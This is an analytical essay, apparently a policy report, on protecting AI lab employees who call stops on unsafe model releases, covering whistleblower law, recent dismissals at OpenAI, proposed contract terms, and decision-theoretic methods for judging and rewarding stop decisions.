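The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower provisions because the provisions could expose trade secrets. The Grassley bill limits this risk by protecting reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company, but not statements to the press.

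Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. In May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed its last action as referral to a Senate committee a year earlier. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass legislation. The amendment was still waiting for a vote in August. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

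| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Is an internal report enough? | Does it protect refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Yes | Not expressly |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of law | Yes | Yes, if taking part would break the law |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Yes | Not expressly |
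| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | No | Not expressly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Shareholder fraud | Yes | Not expressly |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to serious danger | Yes | No |

Most of these laws give little protection to outside evaluators, who test models for a lab but work for somebody else. A lab can also end their access to a model without dismissing anybody. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to protect these evaluators whether or not the lab pays them.

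### At-will employment and company promises

In almost every American state, employment is "at will" unless a contract says otherwise, which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, as long as no law forbids it. A tester dismissed for holding up a launch therefore has to find a law that protected what they did. If the concern fell below SB 53's threshold and involved no breach of law, there may be no such protection.

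A company's own promise not to retaliate may not fill this gap. According to AIWI, an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it, and American technology companies normally include such disclaimers. Some courts have enforced promises in employee handbooks, so an employee might still win, but few people would rely on that when deciding whether to call a stop.

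Confidentiality agreements add to the uncertainty. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office report that found broad agreements deter staff from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because staff don't know they are unenforceable. An SEC rule prohibits even imposing such an agreement, and one company paid an $18 million penalty for breaking it. The rule covers reports of possible securities violations, and nothing similar yet applies to reports about dangerous AI.

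### Vested shares at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign despite having nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Altman said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

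Whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises their allegations that OpenAI required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and made them give up any whistleblower payments they were due. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

Even if OpenAI never took anybody's shares, the threat could have kept people quiet. Staff at a private company can often sell their shares only in sales that the company organises. Excluding a critic from those sales could cost the critic almost as much as cancelling the shares.

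### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, an allegation she denies. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

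OpenAI later put the adult chatbot on hold indefinitely. Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers had trouble filtering out illegal content and that the company's age-detection system was wrong more than 10% of the time. Investors were uneasy, and a senior employee reportedly resigned over the plan.

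The reversal suggests that Beiermeister's concerns had merit. It doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed her, since someone can be right about a product and also have committed misconduct. The short interval between her objections and her dismissal may suggest retaliation, but an employer would also act quickly on a genuine complaint of discrimination. Only the evidence behind the complaint could settle the matter, and it isn't public.

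SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because an adult chatbot is unlikely to cause a catastrophe as large as the law requires. If she believed that the product would break child-protection law, California's general statute might have applied. If her concerns qualified under the proposed federal act, she could have used the timing to argue that her objections contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to show convincingly that it would have dismissed her anyway.

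### The three researchers dismissed in October

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports each member's account of why they were fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's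 interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra and warned that such abrupt dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI responded that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

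These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have broken a rule about how to share a document. OpenAI could have had a sound reason under its policies and still have enforced them more strictly against people it found troublesome. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without seeing the evidence. The published accounts also don't describe any of the three as trying to stop a release.

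The secrecy does harm even if OpenAI was right, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conduct to avoid. Their safest course is to have as little as possible to do with outside evaluators.

### The "Anthropic whistleblower"

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), a report on these dismissals, included a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had reaffirmed a warning in testimony. The whistleblower was almost certainly Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had addressed New York City Council four days earlier. The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

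Coxon told the council that he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He compared the labs to startups that "move fast, break things, fix them later" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing that their companies were focused on safety.

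Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September and announced it on social media, and he testified voluntarily. His remark about unchecked code is a claim about how the labs work, but most of what he said was a forecast. The proposed federal act would give him little protection for that forecast, because a general warning of extinction might not count as a "specific" danger and the act would not protect reports made to a city council.

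Within days of his resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needed to slow down. His warning may have contributed, although the industry had other reasons for alarm that summer. Resigning also let him speak without risking dismissal, but it is a poor substitute for stop authority because someone who has left can no longer see the next model's test results.

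### Is it safer to go outside?

People who advise whistleblowers often cite two statistics. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 the insider had first reported internally, and that people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. A month later, AIWI put the retaliation figure at over 90% and credited it to research by Kohn and others on federal whistleblower laws. Because the sources and numbers don't quite match, "more than nine in ten" is about as precise as the retaliation figure can be.

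The two percentages describe different groups, so comparing them doesn't show whether reporting internally makes retaliation more likely. The 75% refers to people whose information led to an SEC award, and the figure of over 90% to people who suffered retaliation. To work out the chance that someone who reports internally will suffer retaliation, one would need to know how many people report internally and have no trouble afterwards.

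Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 suffer retaliation, 90 of whom had reported internally. The risk of retaliation for reporting internally then depends on how many of the 1,000 reported that way.

| Share who report internally first | Retaliation among them | Retaliation among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 20% |

Internal reporting looks three times as dangerous if the share is 75%, but about half as dangerous if it is 95%. The true share is unknown but probably higher than 75%, because that figure covers only award recipients, all of whom had gone to the SEC. It excludes people who told only their manager, as Somers did.

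Caution about reporting internally is still reasonable, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the company's lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. Stephen Kohn, who leads the center, represents whistleblowers before the SEC and so has a professional interest in reports that go there.

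An engineer who wants to stop a launch can't follow this advice. A regulator is unlikely to act before the release, so the engineer has to tell somebody inside the lab. The engineer can also report to an authority, and where securities law may be at issue, *Digital Realty* is a reason to do so before the company can retaliate.

### What a lab can promise by contract

Without waiting for Congress, a lab can put its promises in a contract that employees and contractors can enforce. The terms below are suggestions, and the time periods in them are judgements.

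1. The lab will not retaliate against anyone who honestly reports a danger, refuses to approve a release that they reasonably think unsafe, or calls a stop. This promise overrides the at-will clause and any disclaimer in the handbook.
2. For 12 months afterwards, the lab may dismiss or demote that person, or cut their pay, only if it gives written reasons and an outside reviewer agrees. The lab may suspend the person's access to its systems at once, but it keeps paying them until the review ends.
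3. The lab has to prove to the reviewer that it would have taken the same step without the report, refusal or stop.
4. The lab may not cancel vested shares, or exclude their owner from a share sale, because of a protected act or a refusal to sign an agreement. If the reviewer finds retaliation, the person's unvested shares vest in full.
5. The lab pays for an independent lawyer of the person's choice, up to a fixed sum, and doesn't see the advice. No confidentiality agreement prevents the person from talking to that lawyer or to a regulator.
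6. The reviewer can see all the lab's records of the concern and the dismissal, including those held by its lawyers.

Shares matter most in this list because they can be worth far more than lost wages. Suppose an engineer with a $400,000 salary and $2 million in unvested shares is dismissed and finds another job six months later. The engineer loses $200,000 in salary and $2 million in shares. Double back pay under the proposed federal act would come to $400,000, leaving the engineer $1.8 million worse off even after winning, before counting any shares from the new employer. A court might award something for the lost shares, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled.

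A right to refuse needs limits, or it would become a veto without a review. The person may decline to sign, and the lab may ask someone else, but it should record the refusal and the reason in the decision record so that whoever signs instead knows a colleague refused. If the person who refused thinks the release shouldn't go ahead at all, they can call a stop.

Gitau and colleagues propose a legal presumption that any dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation. The contract extends the period to a year because a manager could wait until the next performance rating to retaliate. An employee who expected to lose their job might call a stop to gain the protection, so the reviewer can check what managers had written about the person before the call. Knowingly false reports would get no protection.

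An outside review would also have been useful to OpenAI in October. The company said it needed "a high degree of trust" in its staff, and a lab can hardly let someone it suspects of leaking keep their access. Under these terms, it could have cut off the three researchers' access the same day and shown its evidence to the reviewer in confidence. A finding in the company's favour would have been more convincing than its own statement, and the researchers would have had a remedy if the reviewer had found against the company. Paid leave during the review would also give an engineer on a work visa time to look for another job.

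A reviewer who depends on the lab for further work has a reason to please it, so the lab and an elected group of employees could choose the reviewer together, for a single term at a fixed fee. The dismissed person should also remain free to go to court, or the review would become the kind of forced arbitration that the federal bill would ban.

No contract can stop another lab from quietly declining to hire an engineer known for blocking launches. The industry has few large employers, and some of their managers know one another. The engineer's lab can help a little by sharing the engineer's name only with people who need it and by agreeing on a fair reference.

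Staff should be able to get legal advice before they call for a release to be stopped, as well as after a dismissal. A tester who finds a problem the day before a release needs to know within hours which documents they may copy and whether to inform a regulator too. The lab can arrange this by keeping an outside law firm on call for its staff.

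## Judging a stop when the harm never happened

A contract can protect an engineer who calls a stop, but the lab still has to decide whether the call showed good judgement. Once the lab has stopped a release, a decision that prevented a disaster looks the same as one that delayed a harmless product, so the lab has to judge the decision by what people knew at the time.

### When a stop is worth its cost

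A lab should stop a release when

p × L × a > D

where p is the probability that the release causes serious harm, L is the loss if it does, a is the share of that loss a stop would avert, and D is the cost of the delay. Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies a stop:

p > D / (L × a)

L should include losses to everyone, and D should include what users lose by waiting. If a lab expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm and counted only that tenth, it would set its threshold ten times too high.

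Doctors make a similar calculation. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. The doctor should treat, even without being sure, if the probability of infection is above the level at which the benefits of antibiotics balance their harms.

In a hypothetical case, a serious harm would cost $2 billion, a stop would avert all of it, and the delay would cost $40 million. The threshold probability of harm for stopping is $40 million divided by $2 billion, or 2%. The lab believes that 1% of models like this one would cause serious harm, so with no other evidence it should release the model.

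Then a safety test flags the model. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The risk for a flagged model is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 8 / 107 ≈ 7.5%

The chance of harm is well above 2%, so the lab should stop the release. The expected loss from going ahead is about $150 million, nearly four times the cost of the delay. Yet 99 of the 107 stops, about 92%, would be false stops.

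Those false stops are worth having. Releasing all 1,000 models would cause $20 billion in harm, and stopping all of them would cost $40 billion in delay. Stopping only the flagged ones would cost about $8.3 billion, with $4.3 billion from 107 delays and $4 billion from harm caused by the two dangerous models the test missed.

A lab that rewarded only the stops later proved necessary would reward at most eight of these 107 decisions, although all 107 rested on the same evidence and reasoning. Testers would learn to wait for stronger evidence. If a false stop brought as much blame as a necessary one brought praise, a tester would have reason to keep quiet until the risk passed 50%, which is 25 times the lab's threshold.

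Managers can also misread the error rates. In the example, the lab stops 10% of safe models (its false-stop rate) and releases 20% of dangerous ones (its missed-stop rate). Both rates describe how good the test is, but the share of stops that are false also depends on how rare dangerous models are. If 10% of models were dangerous instead of 1%, only 53% of the same test's stops would be false. A manager may be right that nine stops in ten were unnecessary, but that doesn't show that the testers were careless.

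### People judge decisions by how they turn out

Even people who accept this reasoning find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which people judged others' decisions after learning the results. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would probably add five years to a man's life but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, even though they were told the same odds in both versions.

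Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, and all four showed this bias.

The second experiment found the same effect with 41 people and a finer scale. In the fourth, people also predicted how competent the doctor would be in future, and their predictions were lower after bad luck. The fifth used 111 members of a class on decision making that Baron taught. They read about another student who bet twice on drawing a red card, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. If the student won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. If the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. The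 losing student had made the better choice, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck was a good reason to switch decks, whereas the winner had drawn a red card and had good reason to stay.

The third experiment comes closest to a stopped release, because it tested how people judge a choice when they learn what the rejected option would have paid. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he took the $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Across all the gambles, learning what the rejected option would have paid moved the ratings by about 5 points, half as much as the outcome the person actually got. If a lab holds back a model and a rival releases a similar one without trouble, the lab's own staff will probably think less of the decision.

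These were small groups of students judging invented cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 adults online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a larger gap than in the original. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even among the 44 who thought it shouldn't, the gap was 0.75. Neither paper tested managers or decisions about AI, but the effect is strong enough that a lab shouldn't rely on telling its managers to ignore the outcome.

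Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. That is why a disaster leads to an inquiry. But the better the lab records what people knew, the less it has to rely on the result to judge their decision.

### The outcome nobody sees

When a company stops a release, nobody finds out the most important outcome, which is whether the release would have done serious harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, is one example. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), the paper that named the problem, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge lets the defendant go. Wei (2020), in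 *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, adds lending, where the bank sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. He wanted to compare a computer model with the company's loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, he could check whether the borrower repaid. But if an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, he had no repayment record to check because the loan was never made. For those cases, he could only work out the worst and best possible results, by assuming first that every borrower would have defaulted and then that every borrower would have repaid.

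This method shows how little we can learn from an AI lab's release record. Suppose a lab stopped four models and released 16, one of which caused serious harm. The four stopped models could all have been dangerous or all safe.

| | If all four were dangerous | If all four were safe |
|---|---|---|
| False-stop rate (share of safe models stopped) | 0 of 15, or 0% | 4 of 19, or 21% |
| Missed-stop rate (share of dangerous models released) | 1 of 5, or 20% | 1 of 1, or 100% |

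The same record could come from a lab that stops most dangerous models and no safe ones, or from a lab that stops only safe models and releases the only dangerous one. Collecting more outcomes from released models doesn't show which kind of lab it is.

Researchers studying bail can compare judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, since a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have held. That approach needs many similar cases, which a lab doesn't have.

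The problem also affects forecasts. A tester who says that a release has a 60% chance of causing serious harm will usually get it stopped, and then nobody can find out whether 60% was a sensible figure. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) explains that this can let self-interested experts manipulate a decision. One known remedy is to choose at random occasionally, so that any option has some chance of going ahead and having its forecast tested. For a lab, this would mean sometimes releasing a model that it believed to be dangerous, which is unacceptable.

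Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts of a proxy that somebody can check whatever the decision. The proxy has to be related to what the decision maker cares about. In their simulation, software agents rewarded this way learned to pool their information almost as well as a calculation that had all of it. The simulation was simple, with two options and signals that were right two-thirds of the time. But the basic idea suits a lab well, because a lab can't observe the harm from a model it withheld but can still test the model again.

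### Scoring forecasts that somebody can check

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how close probability forecasts came to what happened. For yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

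The score encourages honesty because testers get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a tester believes there is an 80% chance that another team will reproduce a result. If the tester writes down 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

A tester who calls a stop could make the forecasts below before anyone repeats the test. The figures are invented.

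| Forecast | Probability | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent team reproduces the flagged behaviour within 10 days | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The behaviour appears in more than 5% of new test runs | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Outside specialists, not told who flagged it, call it serious | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The lab's previous model behaves the same way | 40% | No | 0.16 |

The average is about 0.16. Four forecasts say little about a person's skill, and even a year's worth may not say much.

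The lab can answer all four questions whether or not it stops the release. Asking "Will customers complain in the first month?" would bring back the selective labels problem, because a stopped model has no customers. The lab also has to run the checks in both cases. If it reproduced results only after a stop, it would never learn whether the warnings that managers overruled were right.

The independent team shouldn't discuss the result with the tester until it has finished, or it may confirm what the tester expects. It should also repeat a random sample of the tests that models passed. This is a safe substitute for releasing models at random, and it can reveal dangerous behaviour the original testers missed.

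Reproducing a behaviour doesn't prove that it would have caused harm. A tester could get excellent scores by reporting trivial faults that show up every time, which is why the third forecast covers how serious the behaviour is. Specialists can disagree about that, and their opinion doesn't show what would have happened.

Even for models a lab does release, the Brier score is poorly suited to scoring forecasts of serious harm because such harm is rare. If the true risk is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the forecaster has understated the danger tenfold, but the error makes the average score worse by less than 0.0001. The lab would need an enormous number of releases to detect the difference.

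### What to write down before the outcome

The draft stop rule already requires a decision record. So that people can judge the decision later, the lab should add the forecasts it will score and separate estimates of p, L and a, each with a range and a reason. The lab should also record what people didn't know and why they didn't wait to find out, so that a tester who had six hours before a launch doesn't look careless next to one who had six weeks.

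*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks already require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment. It also warns that a written case for safety can't rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. A lab that documents only its releases will have a record of the arguments for launching but no comparable record for stopping, so it should document both in the same way.

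The record should consider options between a full release and none. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a lab that can give an AI with hacking skills to defenders before everyone else. In the paper's model, defenders do better with this head start than if the lab releases the AI to everybody at once or to nobody. The estimates of what the AIs can do come from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the result is better as an argument than as a measurement. The paper also gives the real example of Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the AI's public release.

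Each option has its own a and D. In the running example, a full stop at a risk of 7.5% averts an expected $150 million in harm and costs $40 million, for a net gain of $110 million. If a limited release to vetted defenders would avert 90% of that harm and cost $15 million, its net gain would be about $120 million. The full stop passes the test p × L × a > D, but the limited release is the better decision.

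### Reviewers who don't know what happened

Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, people should review it from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. Their results show how hard this is for anyone who already knows the outcome, so it is safer to give the record to reviewers who don't.

Two or three reviewers from outside the team should judge the stop separately. They first see only the evidence, and write down their own estimates and what they would have done. Then they see the actual decision and grade it. A good grade means the people involved looked for the evidence they could have got in time, made estimates that fit it, and acted on those estimates. Reviewers can give a good grade to a decision they would have made differently. The people who ruled on the stop shouldn't be reviewers, because they would be grading themselves.

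The same reviewers should also grade decisions to release. If a lab releases a flagged model with a 7.5% risk of serious harm, more than nine times in ten no such harm will follow and everyone involved will look sensible. In the example, releasing would still be a bad decision because its expected cost is $110 million higher than that of stopping. A lab that reviews only its stops will never find these bad decisions, and will put the people who call stops under more scrutiny than anyone else.

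Keeping reviewers ignorant of the outcome is difficult, since everybody at a lab knows whether a big launch went ahead. But in the first few days they don't know how the decision turned out. The lab should therefore hold the review within about two weeks, before the results of the repeat tests come in, and not change the grade afterwards. For older decisions, it can use outside reviewers and remove names, dates and anything else that identifies the model. An expert may still recognise a famous case, so the lab can ask reviewers to say if they do and leave out those reviewers' grades.

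Someone also has to check that the lab wrote its records when it says it did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine how AI companies make safety decisions, with access to internal records and staff. A lab could send each record to its auditor on the day it was written, so that nobody could improve it later. The auditor would find it harder to discover a record the lab never sent. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

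### What later evidence can tell the lab

After the review, the lab should keep collecting evidence about the model to learn whether the stop should continue and whether the lab's estimates were any good. The evidence shouldn't change the grade unless it shows that somebody left out or misreported something they knew at the time.

Further tests are usually the quickest source of new evidence. Suppose the lab gives the flagged model a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. If the second test also flags the model, the risk rises from 7.5% to 39%. If the model passes, the risk falls to about 1.8%, just under the threshold, and the lab can release it. In the example of 1,000 models, this would cut the number of false stops from 99 to about ten, but the lab would also release one or two additional dangerous models. The second test is worth running if it costs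 less than about $4 million per flagged model. At the $1 million a day assumed earlier, the draft rule's three-day pause would cost $3 million, so it narrowly meets that condition.

Two tests written by the same team will probably miss some of the same problems. The second result then adds less evidence than these figures suggest, and a pass is a weaker reason to release.

A successful fix is another kind of evidence. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after a delay, refused far more disguised requests for hacking help than the previous model. Such an improvement shows that there was a weakness to fix, but not that anyone would have exploited it.

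A rival's release of a comparable model is the closest a lab can get to seeing what would have happened if it had released its own. Suppose that if the lab's flagged model is dangerous, a similar model from a rival has a 50% chance of causing visible harm within six months. Six months without visible harm would then reduce the estimated risk from 7.5% to 3.9%, which is still nearly twice the threshold. People inside the lab will probably treat this as stronger evidence than it is, because they think they now know how their own launch would have gone. They should also ask how comparable the two releases are, since the rival may have had better safeguards or fewer malicious users.

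The rival's release also changes the value of stopping. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar one. A criminal group with money may steal a model or use a foreign one, while an opportunist with few skills may have to wait for something easy to use. In the basic case, Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute, which would mean that 38% of them have one within six months and 85% within two years. The share of the loss that a stop averts, *a*, therefore tends to fall with time, and falls abruptly when a rival releases something similar.

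If the rival's release cut a from 1 to 0.4, the lab's threshold would rise from 2% to 5%. With the risk now at 3.9%, the lab should end the stop. The original decision would still have been right, because the rival's model wasn't available at the time.

### If the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows L or p. Landolt and colleagues call turning capability test scores into risk estimates an open problem, and a figure like $2 billion is at best an informed guess. The lab can change its guesses and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the results for a flagged model, with D held at $40 million, a at 1 and the test's accuracy unchanged.

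| Risk before the test | Risk after a flag | L = $500 million (threshold 8%) | L = $2 billion (threshold 2%) | L = $10 billion (threshold 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | Release | Release | Stop |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | Release | Stop | Stop |
| 1% | 7.5% | Release | Stop | Stop |
| 3% | 20% | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The decision in the running example is fairly robust. With everything else unchanged, stopping remains right until the initial risk falls to about 0.25%, the loss to about $535 million, or the share averted to about 27%. It also remains right with a much less accurate test, until the test wrongly flags 40% of safe models. But if several of these estimates are too high at once, a much smaller error in each is enough to change the decision.

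People whose estimates of p differ by a factor of three may therefore still agree about what to do. When they don't, the table shows which estimate they disagree about, and the lab can investigate it during the pause. A reviewer can also criticise an estimate without knowing the true figure. If a product team puts the initial risk at 0.1% when the lab's last three models of the same kind all had serious faults in testing, the team should have to justify that figure.

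Varying the numbers still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose how far to vary them. Commey compared four ways of releasing a model, from tightly controlled access to publishing it with few restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 18% of the combinations. That figure fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the range of each assumption and rose to 32% when he widened the ranges. A manager who could choose the ranges after seeing the answer could make almost any decision look robust. The lab should have its risk specialists set the ranges for L and a in advance, perhaps once a year, and require anyone who departs from them to explain why in the decision record.

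The method works worst for the largest harms. If L were $1 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.004%, and the lab would have to stop every model in the example, including those that passed the test. Part of the mistake would be using the same 1% probability for a harm 500 times as large. The lab should estimate the probability of each size of harm separately and add up the expected losses. A 1% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $20 million, and a 0.001% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 million. But if the lab put the chance of the larger loss at 0.0001%, the $10 million would drop to $1 million, and no test it can run would show which estimate is right. For harms on that scale, a limit on dangerous capabilities that the lab has agreed to in advance is a better guide than the formula.

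## Choosing what to reward and how

Once reviewers have graded a decision, the lab has to decide how to reward a good grade. The options run roughly from weak to strong: a hold-harmless rule, under which nobody's pay, rating or promotion suffers because the lab stopped a release; recognition; credit in promotion reviews; team goals that a stop can satisfy; cash awards; and executive pay or equity tied to safety. Any of them can go wrong if the lab rewards a stop much less than a launch, or more than a launch.

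### How much a stop should pay

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, study an employer who wants early warning that a project will fail. A worker decides how hard to work on the project, privately learns its chance of success, and reports to the employer, who may cancel it. In the best contract, the worker earns most if the project succeeds and least if it goes ahead and fails. A worker whose warning leads the employer to cancel earns something in between. The amount follows from a simple rule:

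bonus for a cancelled project = z × bonus for a successful one

where z is the lowest chance of success at which the employer wants the project to continue. With these bonuses, the worker gains from cancelling whenever the chance of success is below z and from continuing whenever it is above. The employer can therefore leave the decision to the worker, which is an argument for stop authority as long as the pay is right.

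In the previous section's example, the lab should stop a release when the risk of serious harm is above 2%, so z is 98%. If a safe launch is worth $80,000 to an engineer, a stop should be worth $78,400. This assumes that the engineer always loses the $80,000 when a release causes harm. If the lab traces the harm to the engineer only one time in five, a stop should be worth $79,680. In general, stopping pays when

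p > (1 − s) / q

where p is the risk of serious harm, s is the pay for a stop as a share of the pay for a launch, and q is the chance that the engineer loses the launch pay if harm occurs.

| Pay for a stop, as a share of launch pay | Risk above which stopping pays, if q is 100% | Risk above which stopping pays, if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 50% | 50% | Never pays |
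| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 98% | 2% | 10% |
| 99.6% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 100% | Any risk at all | Any risk at all |

When harm is hard to trace, an award worth half the launch bonus would never make stopping a release worthwhile. An award larger than the launch bonus would make it profitable to stop a model that everyone knows is safe. No lab can set pay precisely enough to hit 99.6% of the launch bonus, so the practical target is to pay the same for stopping as for launching and let engineers' conscience and reviewers' judgment guide the decision.

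Levitt and Snyder also find that early warning makes it harder to reward effort. After a cancellation, nobody learns whether the project would have succeeded, so the employer can't tell a hard worker with bad luck from an idle one. To keep people working, the employer has to offer more for success, and does best by promising to let some projects continue even though they will probably lose money. That may be sensible for a company risking its own money, but it would be indefensible for a release that could hurt outsiders. A lab also has less need to make such a promise. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the outcome is the employer's only evidence of effort, but a lab that stops a release still has the trained AI and can measure how good it is.

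### A hold-harmless rule

The simplest way to get close to equal pay is to set the team's bonus at the release gate, based on the quality of its work so far, and pay it on the planned launch date whatever the reviewers decide. The rule should cover the product team as well as the person who called the stop. Forty engineers who each lose $20,000 because of one tester have a strong reason to resent that tester. Paying them would cost $800,000, or 2% of the $40 million the delay costs in the running example.

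Candidate drugs pass through a series of gates, much as AI models do, and some companies reward managers for getting drugs through. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, found that after a company tied managers' pay to this goal, the managers moved more of the company's own drugs into clinical trials, including less promising ones. Companies choose when to introduce these rewards, so something else that changed at the same time might explain part of the result.

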